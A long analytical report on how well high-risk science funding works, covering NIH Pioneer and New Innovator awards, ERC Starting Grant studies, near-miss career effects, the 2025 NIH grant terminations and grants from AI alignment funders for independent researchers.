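Anderson reports that the Pioneers' papers had a longer "tail" of citations than the R01 papers, meaning that some drew exceptionally many. The difference between the two distributions was not statistically significant (p = 0.34), but the evaluators used a test that compares whole distributions and is not very sensitive to differences at the extremes. With only 35 awards, the result is compatible with either no effect or an important one.

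The comparison with HHMI is the most favorable to the Pioneer Award. Experts rated the two groups' work about equally, although HHMI's support was worth about 60 per cent more. HHMI also reappointed about 80 per cent of its investigators after five years, while Pioneers had to find new funding. Both schemes let scientists change direction, which a 2011 study by Azoulay and colleagues linked to more outstanding papers. Anderson therefore thought flexibility was unlikely to explain the remaining differences, and suggested that the causes might be the level and stability of funding, the scientists themselves or their fields.

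The random sets of R01s show what else NIH could have bought for $87.5 million. Each set contained between 64 and 100 grants, so the same money would have supported two or three times as many projects. This comparison holds cost constant but not the quality of the scientists, because NIH had chosen Pioneers partly for their past achievements. Anderson listed differences in investigators, their subjects and the terms of the award as possible reasons for the different results. He concluded that, in general, more funding appears to lead to more impact, which is an argument for larger grants whether or not they are meant for risky work.

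### What happened to individual Pioneer projects

Lal, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award (NDPA)*, wrote case studies of 22 scientists who won the award in 2004 or 2005. They interviewed the winners and had about three outside experts judge the results of each project. These experts knew they were assessing Pioneers, unlike those in the later comparison, and worked partly from research summaries that the winners had edited and approved.

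In 51 of 62 ratings, the experts agreed that the research was pioneering, and in 36 of those they agreed strongly. They were less convinced that it had needed a Pioneer Award. In 25 of 61 ratings, they disagreed that ordinary funding was unlikely to have produced the same results.

Karl Deisseroth's project was one of the clear successes. He had proposed to develop a new technology by applying his earlier methods to new biomedical problems. By the time of the study, he had met his broad goals or was still making progress towards them. His award had led to ten papers with 199 citations, and the experts called him a major contributor to his field who had developed new techniques. Another Pioneer, who won a year earlier, had made a similar kind of proposal. The plan evolved during the grant, which led to eight papers with 34 citations. The experts identified no significant contribution to the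 field by 2011, though the results could have proved useful later.

The experts described 11 of the 22 winners as major contributors and saw no significant contribution from six. Two scientists appear in both groups because the experts disagreed about them even after the research was done, much as reviewers had disagreed about some of the original applications.

The case studies also give no failure rate. Lal, Lee and colleagues classified 14 projects as having met their broad goals or still making progress, and eight as having evolved from the original plan. Neither category separates out projects that missed their aims.

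## What studies of ERC Starting Grants found

The ERC's competitions are large enough to support stronger comparisons than NIH's evaluators could make. Between 2007 and 2013, the ERC received about 43,000 applications across all its grant types and funded about 4,400. Two research teams have used records from those years. One asked whether panels chose scientists who do unusual research, and whether winners then did more of it. The other asked whether winning led scientists to publish more and better work.

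### How panels treated applicants with novel records

In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) had no access to the proposals or the reviewers' comments, so they inferred applicants' willingness to take risks from the applicants' earlier papers. The ERC supplied the data, and Veugelers sat on its governing Scientific Council from 2013 to 2018.

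Their novelty measure looks for pairs of journals in a paper's reference list that no earlier paper had cited together. A new pair counts for more if the two journals usually appear in different company:

score of a new pair = 1 − cosine similarity of the two journals' co-citation records

A journal's co-citation record lists how often papers have cited it alongside every other journal, here over the previous three years. Suppose papers have cited journal A 8 times alongside a chemistry journal, 6 times alongside a physics journal and never alongside an economics journal, so its record is (8, 6, 0). Journal B's record is (6, 8, 0) and journal C's is (0, 6, 8). The similarity between A and B is 0.96, so the first paper to cite them together scores 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 for that pair. The similarity between A and C is 0.36, so the first paper to cite that pair scores 0.64.

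The researchers identified the most novel 1 per cent of papers in each field and year. They counted an applicant's record as highly novel if it included at least one such paper from the five years before the call, and 14 per cent of applicants qualified. The same three researchers had earlier found that highly novel papers are more likely than others to become highly cited, and also more likely to end up among the least cited. The measure therefore captures risk in the sense of widely varying results. It is a weaker guide to what an applicant proposed, since someone with one highly novel paper can still submit a conventional project.

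Although the ERC had called for high-risk research, applicants' papers were no more likely than the world average to be highly novel. They were, however, almost four times as likely to be among the top 1 per cent most cited.

Applicants with and without novel records won grants at similar rates overall. But among applicants with the same number of papers, in the same field, country and year, those with novel records were less likely to win. The number of papers is probably the most important of these controls, because prolific scientists are more likely both to have at least one highly novel paper and to win.

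For early-career applicants, the estimated penalty was −0.213 in a probit model, a statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes whose coefficients are not percentage points. A penalty of this size would lower a 10 per cent chance of funding, roughly the average at the time, to about 6.8 per cent, a reduction of about a third.

A strong citation record reduced the penalty but did not remove it. The table converts the estimates for early-career applicants into chances of funding, assuming a 10 per cent chance for someone with neither kind of paper.

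| Papers in the previous five years | Coefficient | Implied chance of funding |
|---|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 0 | 10.0% |
| Highly novel only | −0.255 | 6.2% |
| Both highly novel and highly cited | 0.306 | 16.5% |
| Highly cited only | 0.462 | 20.6% |

A record of novel research lowered an applicant's chances by about four percentage points, whether or not the applicant had a highly cited paper. This was a relative drop of 38 per cent for applicants without such a paper and 20 per cent for those with one. Panels rewarded past success much more than they penalized past novelty.

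Veugelers and colleagues describe the penalty as larger for early-career scientists, defined as those 2 to 12 years past the PhD. Starting Grants covered this range until 2013, when the ERC moved the older half to Consolidator Grants. The estimate for established applicants was −0.172, which would cut a 10 per cent chance to about 7.3 per cent. The difference between the two groups is less than half its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. It also shrinks or disappears under other measures of novelty. The evidence that early-career applicants faced a penalty is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their penalty was larger.

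The applicant's institution seems to matter too. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), also reports that the penalty for novelty was greater outside top host institutions. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) report in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* that early-career applicants at top hosts faced no penalty. They suggest that panels tolerate novelty from people in environments they trust. Top institutions may also give applicants more help in explaining unusual work, or hire the people whose unusual work is best. Whatever the reason, a young scientist at a less famous university faces the greatest pressure to look conventional and may also have the fewest other sources of money.

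The researchers had expected the penalty mainly in the first round, when panel members have many applications to read and may rely on citation counts and journal rankings. Highly novel papers do badly on both at first, because they gain recognition more slowly and tend to appear in lower-ranked journals. But early-career applicants paid a similar penalty in the second round, after panels had read the full proposals and interviewed the candidates.

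The penalty was smaller when the researchers widened the definition to the top 5 per cent of papers by novelty, which 43 per cent of applicants had. In the second round it was no longer significant. Panels seem to have penalised moderately unusual scientists only slightly, and the most unusual ones more.

Panel discussions may help explain this. In a study described by Franzoni and Veugelers, Feliciani and colleagues measured the novelty of the proposals themselves in ten years of applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar marks, but after panel meetings novel proposals were 7 to 9 per cent less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same average mark. ERC panels also usually try to reach consensus, which can let a cautious member prevail. One former ERC panel member advised applicants not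 to be fooled by the slogan "high risk, high gain" and added, "do not forget the feasibility aspects".

### Did winners do more novel work?

A funder that selects cautious scientists might still make them bolder by giving them five years of funding. To test this, Veugelers and colleagues recorded whether each applicant had published a highly novel paper in the five years before the call and whether she did so in the five years after. They used difference-in-differences to compare winners with rejected applicants.

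They found no significant effect on established scientists. Early-career winners, however, became more likely to publish highly novel work relative to applicants whom panels had rejected in the second round. The estimated effect was 0.283 on the model's scale, and it has two parts:

0.114 (rise among winners) + 0.169 (fall among rejected finalists) = 0.283

About 60 per cent of the effect therefore comes from the decline among people who did not get the grant. The proportion is the same if the comparison group includes applicants rejected in the first round.

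How much of the 0.283 to credit to the grant depends on why the rejected finalists published less novel work. They may have lacked the money for unusual projects. If so, the winners would probably have cut back too without the grant, and the whole 0.283 is a fair estimate of its effect on them.

The researchers cautiously favor another explanation, that rejection taught these applicants that funders do not reward risk. About 37 per cent of unsuccessful Starting Grant applicants apply again, which gives them a reason to make their records look safer. If the researchers are right, the competition caused the decline, and the rise among winners better measures what the grant enabled. About half the finalists win, so a fall of 0.169 among the losers would more than offset a rise of 0.114 among the winners, and the ERC could be discouraging at least as much novel work as it funds.

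Chance could also produce this pattern, because highly novel papers are rare. Suppose every applicant has a 14 per cent chance of publishing one in any five-year period. Panels penalize applicants who happen to have published one, so 12 per cent of winners and 16 per cent of rejected finalists have one before the call. Over the next five years, both groups return to 14 per cent. Difference-in-differences would then show a gain of four percentage points for winners relative to rejected finalists, even though nobody had changed how they worked.

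The estimates partly fit this pattern. Winners began 0.228 behind the rejected finalists and ended 0.055 ahead, so most of the change closed a gap that selection had probably helped to create. The researchers found no diverging trends before the call, but that check could miss the problem if panels judged the five years as a whole. When they used the top 5 per cent of papers, or a different measure based on uncommon journal pairs, the selection penalty shrank and the grant's effect disappeared. A rebound from selection would produce this result, but so would applicants giving up only the kind of work that panels disliked.

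The choice of comparison group may also exaggerate the effect. The researchers left out 340 failed applications from people who won an ERC grant within the next five years. This kept ERC-funded work out of the comparison but removed some of the strongest rejected applicants. The effect was significant in the physical sciences and engineering but not in the life sciences, where a comparison with NIH's awards would be most useful.

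In a 2025 conference abstract, *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?*, Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz report that ERC funding did not increase novelty. They compared funded researchers with unfunded applicants of similar excellence and found that the funded group relied more on established knowledge. The result is preliminary because an abstract is too brief to show how well they matched the two groups, but it adds to the reasons for doubting that the grant makes its holders much bolder.

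### Winners and near misses

The grant could improve a scientist's research without making it more novel. Veugelers and colleagues found no significant effect on a winner's chance of publishing a paper in the most-cited 1 per cent in the five years after the call. *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) followed applicants for up to nine years after the decision. The study started with everyone who reached the second round between 2007 and 2013, and its main sample included 2,117 winners of Starting Grants and 1,404 rejected applicants.

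The first analysis used a regression discontinuity design around the funding line. For Starting Grants as a whole, it found no significant effect in any year on the number of articles, the number in top-ranked journals, the h-index or citations relative to similar papers.

Physics was the exception, as physicists who narrowly won a Starting Grant published more articles and had a higher h-index than those who narrowly lost. But the economists examined five measures of output and quality for two types of grant in 11 fields, or 110 combinations. If the grants had no effect, five or six of these would be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance. The physics result could be real, but it needs confirmation from later competitions.

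The overall result does not rule out a moderate effect. When the economists compared the same groups' publication counts before the grant, the margin of error was about 4.5 articles in either direction. Scientists' totals differ more over the next nine years, so the later comparisons are probably less precise. The economists still found no clear advantage for the winners, even though they removed rejected applicants who later won an ERC grant, which should have made the winners look better by comparison.

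Applicants who narrowly missed a grant may have done as well as winners because they found other money. Winners' later papers acknowledged more EU grants, even after allowing for the ERC grant itself, but the total number of grants acknowledged did not differ significantly between the groups. Ghirelli and colleagues could count grants but not their value, and the count includes grants held by co-authors. Still, the study seems to compare scientists who had an ERC grant with scientists who had other grants, rather than funded with unfunded research. Similarly, finalists for the New Innovator Award were almost as successful as the winners at getting R01s later.

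The economists then used difference-in-differences to include winners ranked far above the funding cutoff. They compared changes in winners' output with changes among the better-ranked half of the rejected finalists. The table shows the results for Starting Grants after nine years.

| Comparison | Output and quality | EU grants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants just above and just below the line | No significant difference, except in physics | More for winners |
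| All winners and the better-ranked rejected finalists | More articles in the top 1% of journals and a higher h-index for winners | More for winners |
| Lower-ranked winners and the same finalists | No significant difference | More for winners |
| Higher-ranked winners and the same finalists | More articles, more in top journals and a higher h-index for winners | More for winners |

The two methods can both be right because one measures the average gain across all winners and the other measures the gain for those near the funding line. If the top five of ten winners each publish four extra papers because of the grant and the other five publish no extra papers, the average gain is two papers, but a comparison at the funding line shows no gain. The scientists whom panels rank highest may gain more because they have better ideas for using the money. Gains across all winners were clearest in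 chemistry, medicine, earth and space science, and two groups of social sciences and humanities. Ghirelli and colleagues point out that research in these fields is expensive, so a large grant may matter more there.

But difference-in-differences is also more vulnerable to selection. The economists found similar trends in both groups in the five years before the call and adjusted for earlier publications. Even so, a panel that has read a proposal and interviewed the applicant may know that her best work is about to appear. Any resulting bias would be greatest among the highest-ranked winners, the group in which the economists found the gains. Later EU grants may also have paid for some of the extra output.

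The gains generally took seven years or more to appear. This helps explain why the novelty study, which stopped after five, found no increase in highly cited papers. It is also a reason not to judge a five-year grant as soon as it ends.

None of these results shows whether the grant encouraged risk. Ghirelli and colleagues could not find a credible measure of high-risk research in their data. Bolder work could also leave the average unchanged.

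If applicants just above and below the funding line go on to do equally well, the ERC gains little from the effort its panels spend on separating them. The economists suggest that trials of partly random selection could show whether a lottery would work better for this group.

### Careers and finished projects

The EU-funded MERCI project (Monitoring European Research Council's Implementation of Excellence) compared the careers and independence of Starting Grant holders with those of rejected applicants. Publication records do not show whether scientists control their own research. This independence matters for high-risk work because a scientist in someone else's laboratory usually cannot risk several years on her own idea. Panels may favor people who are already close to a permanent post, so a difference in careers between winners and rejected applicants would not by itself show the grant's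 effect.

The ERC also has expert panels regularly assess a random sample of finished projects, and Veugelers and colleagues note that the panels have found excellent science. Random sampling prevents the ERC from showing reviewers only its successes. NIH's outside reviewers, by contrast, read papers that New Innovators had chosen themselves. But the ERC's reviews have no comparison group, so they cannot separate the grant's effect from the quality of the people who won it.

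The same problem affects simple counts of successful papers. According to Ghirelli and colleagues, ERC grants had produced about 150,000 articles, of which 6,100, or 4 per cent, appeared in journals ranked in the top 1 per cent. In the novelty study, 3.7 per cent of the papers that applicants had published before they applied were among the most-cited 1 per cent in their fields, and that figure includes applicants the ERC later rejected. Journal rank and citations are different measures, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the ERC's strong publication record reflects who applies.

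### The ERC's reply

The Science|Business article *Funder has not lived up to its aim to back "high risk" proposals* reported the novelty study as evidence that the ERC had failed to support applicants with novel records. Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied in Science|Business that the study did not justify this conclusion. She pointed out that unusual combinations of journals capture only one kind of novelty, that the researchers had not seen the proposals, and that many applicants with novel records win grants.

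These are fair limits on what the study can show. Leptin also described the difference in success rates as slight. That is reasonable for a gap of about three percentage points, but less so when the same gap means losing a third of an applicant's chances. She added that the difference does not appear among more senior applicants. It does appear in the 2022 working paper, although the estimate is smaller and less certain than for early-career scientists.

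Leptin's main explanation was that many of these applicants probably work across disciplines. The ERC has long known that proposals spanning several fields are slightly less likely to be funded, which she called "an effect that nobody wants". The explanation is plausible, because ERC panels follow disciplinary lines and the novelty measure rewards papers that connect distant fields. However, it offers a likely cause of the penalty and does not show that there is no penalty. If it is correct, the ERC may be able to help by improving how panels share such proposals, without asking reviewers to accept more risk of failure.

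The ERC has also stopped asking panels to judge feasibility in the first round, because its Scientific Council decided that the criterion worked against high-risk projects. This may help applicants whose ideas are hard to prove in a short synopsis. But early-career applicants with records of novel research faced a similar penalty in the second round, which the change does not affect.

Panels are also busier now than in 2007–2013, when each typically assessed 100 to 200 applications in the first round, according to Veugelers and colleagues. If novel applicants lose out partly because hurried reviewers look up citation counts, the heavier workload could offset some of the benefit of dropping feasibility as a criterion.

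## What winning or narrowly missing an early grant does to a career

Scientists who narrowly missed an ERC Starting Grant went on to publish about as much as those who narrowly won one. But publication counts do not show who stopped applying for grants or left research, and both matter to a young scientist deciding whether to propose something risky. A Dutch study and an American study each followed near-miss applicants for eight years or more and found that many dropped out of later competitions. The Dutch study also found that near-miss applicants fell steadily further behind winners in funding, while the American study found that those who stayed wrote better-cited papers than the winners.

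### The Dutch Veni grant

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied the Veni, a €250,000 grant that the Dutch research council, NWO, gives to recent PhDs. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of early success to bring more success, even to people who are no more able than their rivals. Because NWO funds Veni applicants strictly in order of their scores, the researchers could use a regression discontinuity design, comparing the two applicants ranked just above the funding cutoff with the two just below it.

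| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for NWO's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10–16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Applicants with neighboring ranks differed in their chances of winning a mid-career grant only when the funding line fell between them. Winning the Veni grant, rather than a small difference in ability, therefore probably caused the gap.

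Near misses lost ground partly because only 40 per cent of them applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59 per cent of the Veni winners. Among those who applied, about 25 per cent of the near misses won (10 ÷ 40), compared with 44 per cent of the Veni winners (26 ÷ 59). If the near misses had applied as often as the winners and still won a quarter of the time, about 15 per cent of them would have won a grant instead of 10 per cent, closing 5 points of the 16-point gap. If the winners had applied as rarely as the near misses, the gap would have shrunk by about 8 points. The lower application rate therefore explains roughly a third to a half of the gap. The near misses had chosen not to compete; Bol and colleagues found that they were no more likely than the winners to have left academia or the country.

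The rest of the gap comes from the winners' higher success rate, and better research does not seem to explain it. Paper counts, citation counts and the h-index showed no jump at the funding line, before or after the award. Reviewers may have treated the earlier grant as a sign of quality, or the grant may have given winners time to write a stronger proposal, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

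Small differences in rank led to large differences in later funding. The lowest-ranked Veni winners had received about €40,000 more than the highest-ranked losers after four years and €180,000 more after eight. These figures exclude the Veni itself but include two later NWO grants and the ERC's Starting and Consolidator Grants. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which costs nothing and might persuade more of them to try again.

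The pattern may be weaker elsewhere, since New Innovator finalists later won R01s almost as often as the winners.

### Near misses at NIH

In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) examined R01 applications from 1990 to 2005 by scientists who had first applied to NIH within the previous three years. They compared 561 narrow winners with 623 near misses. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics, including earlier papers, citations and the standing of their institutions. The winners then received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

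A near miss drove some scientists out of the NIH system. In the year after the decision, the share still active in the system was about 11 percentage points lower among near misses, counting as active anyone who applied for or received an NIH grant at some later point. The regression discontinuity estimate was that one near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the system over ten years by 12.6 percentage points. Some of these people may have continued with other funding or taken good jobs in industry, so leaving the system did not necessarily mean that their careers had failed.

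The near misses who stayed published as many papers as the narrow winners, and 16.1 per cent of their papers in the first five years were among the most-cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 per cent for the winners. The gap was similar in the next five years. The near misses were also more likely to publish clinical trials, and clinical trials cited a larger share of their papers.

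For many of those who stayed, the setback was mostly temporary. Their NIH funding over the first five years was only $0.29 million lower than the winners', much less than the value of an R01, so many must have won other grants fairly soon. Over the next five years, their funding did not differ significantly from the winners'.

### Did failure improve them?

Two things could explain why scientists who narrowly miss a grant but stay in research write better papers. The setback may teach them something or make them work harder. Or weaker scientists may be more likely to leave after a setback, which raises the average of those who remain without improving anyone's work.

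Wang and colleagues tested the second explanation by removing scientists from the winning group until both groups had lost the same share. They removed winners who had published many papers but few highly cited ones, to raise the winning group's success rate as far as possible. The near misses still did better. The researchers concluded that departures might explain part of the gap but not all of it.

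The test is strict, but it relies on the assumption that everyone who stayed after a near miss would also have stayed after a win. If that holds, the near-miss scientists who stayed correspond to some subset of the winners who stayed, and the test compares them with the best subset available. The assumption fails if the two groups leave for different reasons.

Suppose that 100 scientists narrowly win a grant and 100 narrowly miss one. In each group, 50 are having a good run, with 20 per cent of their papers becoming highly cited, and 50 are not, with 10 per cent. Everyone publishes the same number of papers, and the grant decision has no effect on quality. Near misses decide whether to apply again based on how their recent papers have done, so all 50 on a good run stay, along with 20 of the others. Winners leave for unrelated reasons, such as family or a job offer, so 40 of each kind stay.

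| Invented example | Near misses who stay | Winners who stay | Winners after the removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a good run | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Others | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Share of papers highly cited | 17.1% | 15.0% | 15.7% |

The near misses still outperform the winners after the test, even though nobody improved by failing, because the test cannot add back the ten winners who left while they were doing well.

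Wang and colleagues' other checks do not fully remove this selection problem. The near misses and winners who stayed had similar records before the decision, which counts against strong selection on past performance, but what happened afterwards may also have affected who stayed. The regression discontinuity deals with differences that existed when reviewers scored the applications, but the citation analysis covered only scientists who remained active, which was partly a result of the decision. The finding that near misses are more likely to leave is therefore more secure than the finding that failure improves those who stay.

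The study found no mechanism that explained the gap between near misses and narrow winners. Changes in collaborators, institutions or research direction did not account for it, and neither did a move toward more novel work. Near misses showed only a slight tendency to publish on fashionable topics. These results give little reason to think that rejection makes scientists bolder, and rejected ERC finalists moved away from novel work.

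### How the two findings fit together

Bol and colleagues measured later funding for everyone near the funding cutoff, including people who never applied again and so received nothing. Wang and colleagues' main results cover only the papers of scientists who remained active. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant can therefore receive less money as a group, while those who remain active write better papers than the winners. In both studies, a narrow loss led some scientists to stop competing.

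The Dutch and NIH studies differ on how long the funding gap lasted. It was still growing in the Netherlands after eight years but had vanished at NIH in the second five-year period. Much of that difference could come from leaving out scientists who had dropped out. Americans who narrowly missed a grant could also apply for another R01 fairly quickly, whereas the Dutch scheme sorts people into successive career stages.

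For a funder that cares only about the number of highly cited papers, the gains and losses at NIH may roughly cancel. Suppose that 80 of 100 narrow winners (an invented figure) and 68 of 100 near misses stay, and that each publishes ten papers in five years. At the rates Wang and colleagues found, the winners would produce about 106 highly cited papers and the near misses about 109. This count leaves out the loss to the 12 additional people who left.

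*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) helps explain why applicants who narrowly miss a grant publish about as much as those who win one. The study used all R01 applications from 1980 to 2000, from scientists at every career stage. Winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent, which implies that a typical applicant would have published about 14 papers anyway. An ordinary regression gave the same result as an instrumental-variable estimate, which tries to isolate differences in funding unrelated to the applicant's quality.

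Jacob and Lefgren's estimate of one extra paper from a $1.7 million grant compares winners with unsuccessful applicants, so it does not measure the total output of the research. They argue that the result fits a competitive funding market, in which a good scientist who loses one grant can often find another. A scientist with an unusual project may have fewer alternatives, so winning or losing a grant could affect her more than the average applicant.

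Postdoctoral funding seems to affect whether scientists become independent researchers at all. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* examined people who applied for NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1996 and 2008. A fellowship raised the chance of later winning an NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and of winning an R01 by 4.6 to 6.1 points.

### The funder's risk and the scientist's

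A high-risk grant is more of a gamble for a new PI, who usually has only one or two projects, than for the funder, which can spread its money over many. In the earlier example of a year's New Innovator awards, 30 projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough. The funder therefore has about a 96 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough, while each scientist has a 90 per cent chance of having none.

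A funder that backs 30 independent projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough, has a 96 per cent chance of at least one. Suppose instead that all 30 rely on the same new technique, which has a 50 per cent chance of working. If it works, each project has a 20 per cent chance of a breakthrough, and if not, none has any. Each scientist's chance is still 10 per cent, but the funder's chance of at least one breakthrough falls to about 50 per cent. A funder that favours fashionable techniques can therefore lose much of the benefit of having many projects.

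Now suppose that a scientist needs good results to keep her job. A conventional project gives her a 60 per cent chance of getting them. The risky project gives her a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough, which would be enough, and if it misses, a chance *s* that she will have other results good enough to keep her post. The risky project is at least as safe for her when:

0.1 + 0.9*s* ≥ 0.6

This requires *s*, the share of failed projects that leave her with enough to keep her job, to be about 56 per cent or more. If *s* is only 30 per cent, her chance of keeping the job is 37 per cent, and she has a strong reason to choose the conventional project even if the funder would prefer the risky one. A funder can therefore make risk more attractive by improving what happens to people whose projects fail, even if breakthroughs become no more likely.

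### What protects the individual

Research that misses its aim still tends to produce something publishable, and this is the most common protection for a scientist's career. In *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s*, Riley, Bibb and colleagues (2020) found that only 2.4 per cent of 27,016 R01s and similar grants funded by NIH between 2008 and 2014 had produced no paper within five years of the project's start. But most of the grants they studied were ordinary ones backed by preliminary data, and a single minor paper may not save a career.

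The number of papers a scientist publishes does seem to matter for winning later grants. Michelson (2022), in *Association of publication record and independent NIH funding*, followed 6,744 holders of NIH career development awards, which support people preparing to become independent. About 58 per cent later won an R01 or equivalent grant. At any given time, those with five to nine first-author papers were winning these grants at a 59 per cent higher rate than those with none. Abler scientists may both publish more and win more grants, so the figure probably overstates the effect of publishing more. But the link gives young scientists a reason to keep a productive side project going, as some New Innovators did, even though that takes time from the risky one.

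Universities mostly set their own tenure rules. If Ana's university reviews her for tenure in her sixth year there, she will have to submit her record in about 2030, with two years of her New Innovator Award still to run. The university could delay the review until the award ends, though that would prolong her uncertainty, or it could ask outside experts whether the failed experiments were worth trying.

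Follow-on funding matters most when the first grant runs out. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, tracked 1,496 scientists who won their first R01-equivalent grant from NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 57 per cent had won new R01-equivalent funding. They note that across NIH, first-time R01 holders drop out fastest four to five years after the award, about when the money ends.

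Even a short funding gap can cause a laboratory to lose staff. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked university payroll transactions to earnings and tax records. In laboratories with a single R01, a funding interruption of more than 30 days raised the probability that staff were no longer working in the US by 3 percentage points. This was a 40 per cent increase, which implies a rise from about 7.5 to 10.5 per cent. By the time a PI's funding returns, the people who knew how to run the experiments may have left. A modest bridging grant could prevent some of these departures.

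### The grants NIH terminated in 2025

These protections help little if the funder withdraws the grant for reasons unrelated to the research. Between February and August 2025, NIH terminated 2,291 active grants and cancelled $2.45 billion of their funding. According to Higher Ed Dive (2026), the terminations followed NIH guidance against funding certain topics and a directive from President Trump to remove "equity-related" grants.

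Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*, used public records to sort the terminated grants by the holder's rank.

| Rank of grant holder | Terminated grants | Original value | Share of value cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 1,044 | $3.42 billion | 50.3% |
| Associate professor | 366 | $705 million | 42.4% |
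| Assistant professor | 251 | $283 million | 33.2% |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 100 | $20.7 million | 35.6% |
| Doctoral student | 279 | $21.2 million | 30.2% |
| Others | 251 | $635 million | 52.4% |

Assistant professors, postdocs and doctoral students held 630 of the grants, or 27 per cent, but these figures imply that they lost only about $108 million, or 4 per cent of the cancelled money. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the terminations disproportionately affected early-career researchers, but the table does not establish this because they did not compare the terminated grants with all the grants NIH was funding at the time. Early-career holders also lost a smaller share of each grant's value than professors did.

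The stronger argument is that a small loss can do more damage to someone who has no other grant. Higher Ed Dive reported that Oliveira and colleagues found early-career researchers more likely to depend on a single grant. Their paper does say that such researchers typically rely on one grant, but it cites earlier research for this, and they did not count how many grants each person held. The claim is plausible because many training awards pay for the recipient's own position. A professor who loses one of three grants can move staff to the other two, unless all three are on topics the funder has decided to drop.

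A spokeswoman for the US health department told Fierce Biotech that NIH had spent its full budget in 2025 and supported scientists at all career stages (*NIH grant cuts hit women, early-career scientists the hardest*, 2026). Litigation over the terminated grants was still under way when Higher Ed Dive reported on the analysis in March 2026.

It is too early to know how many of the affected scientists will leave research. *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients* (Shalev, Nowels and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,904 holders of NIH career development awards. Eighteen per cent said they were much less likely to continue in research than a year earlier, and 18 per cent reported funding disruptions. People whose careers were in trouble may have been more likely to respond, and some who expect to leave will stay.

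## What alignment funders offer early-career and independent researchers

NIH and the ERC pay a host institution, which may keep a scientist employed for a while after her project fails or her grant ends. An independent researcher has no such employer, so her income usually ends with her grant. Several AI alignment funders support independent researchers, including people who have never worked on alignment. Their application forms are short, and the main programmes do not limit eligibility by years since the PhD. But the grants are small, many last only a few months, and one of the best-known funding sources closed in August 2026.

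### Grants for changing careers

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, makes career development grants to people who want to work on reducing global catastrophic risks, especially those from AI and biology. According to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, applicants can be at any career stage and in any country. Grants can pay for graduate study, a postdoc, an unpaid internship, independent study or a period of exploration. Its examples include a recent physics PhD who wants six months to learn machine learning and try projects in interpretability, the study of how an AI model works internally. Another is a professor who wants a year's sabbatical to look for ways to contribute.

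The application consists of a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a two-page CV, academic transcripts and a few further questions, whereas a New Innovator applicant writes an essay of up to ten pages. Coefficient Giving aims to review applications within six weeks, and sometimes holds a short video interview or consults outside experts. In May 2026 it began evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs similar grants. Coefficient Giving expected the arrangement to last several weeks and kept the final decision for itself.

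Coefficient Giving accepts that applicants' plans may be "uncertain or even unlikely to work out", but it wants evidence that they have thought about which careers the grant could lead to and how those careers would reduce catastrophic risk. The risk it accepts is therefore mostly that a grantee won't enter the field. Its grants can fund a conventional master's degree that involves no high-risk research.

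Coefficient Giving also asks whether its money would make a difference, and may turn down strong applicants who have equivalent support elsewhere. Recipients must report any other income, and the funder may then change the size or length of the grant. This keeps it from paying for what someone else already covers, but makes it harder for recipients to hedge. A New Innovator can keep safer projects going alongside the award, whereas someone on a career development grant who takes a part-time job as insurance may have the grant reduced.

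Recipients have some freedom to change their plans and can receive more than one grant. Bryce Cai received a grant to spend three to six months moving into technical AI safety, and planned to work through introductory projects. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship, he dropped that plan with the funder's support. Cecil Abungu received one grant for a year of research on AI governance and a second for a PhD. Coefficient Giving chose these cases to illustrate the programme, so they show what it allows but may not be typical.

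Someone who already has the training and wants to do alignment research is a less obvious fit. A second programme, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, accepts applications from individuals for training, mentorship, events and publications, but it is not primarily for direct work in fields such as alignment research.

### One application to the Long-Term Future Fund

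For years, independent researchers could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for money for such a project. The LTFF belonged to EA Funds, a group of charitable funds associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. According to EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 each on average.

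In the summer of 2023, the LTFF published a list of fictional but representative grants. One closely resembled a request for $75,000 from a recent master's graduate in machine learning, who would spend nine months studying how to test AI systems for safety in collaboration with a senior researcher.

Dina could apply at any time. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* estimated that an application would take less than an hour. The LTFF assigned each application to one of its managers. Dina's manager could interview her, read her earlier work, contact her references or consult an outside expert. The manager then scored the application from −5 to +5, other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average score exceeded a threshold.

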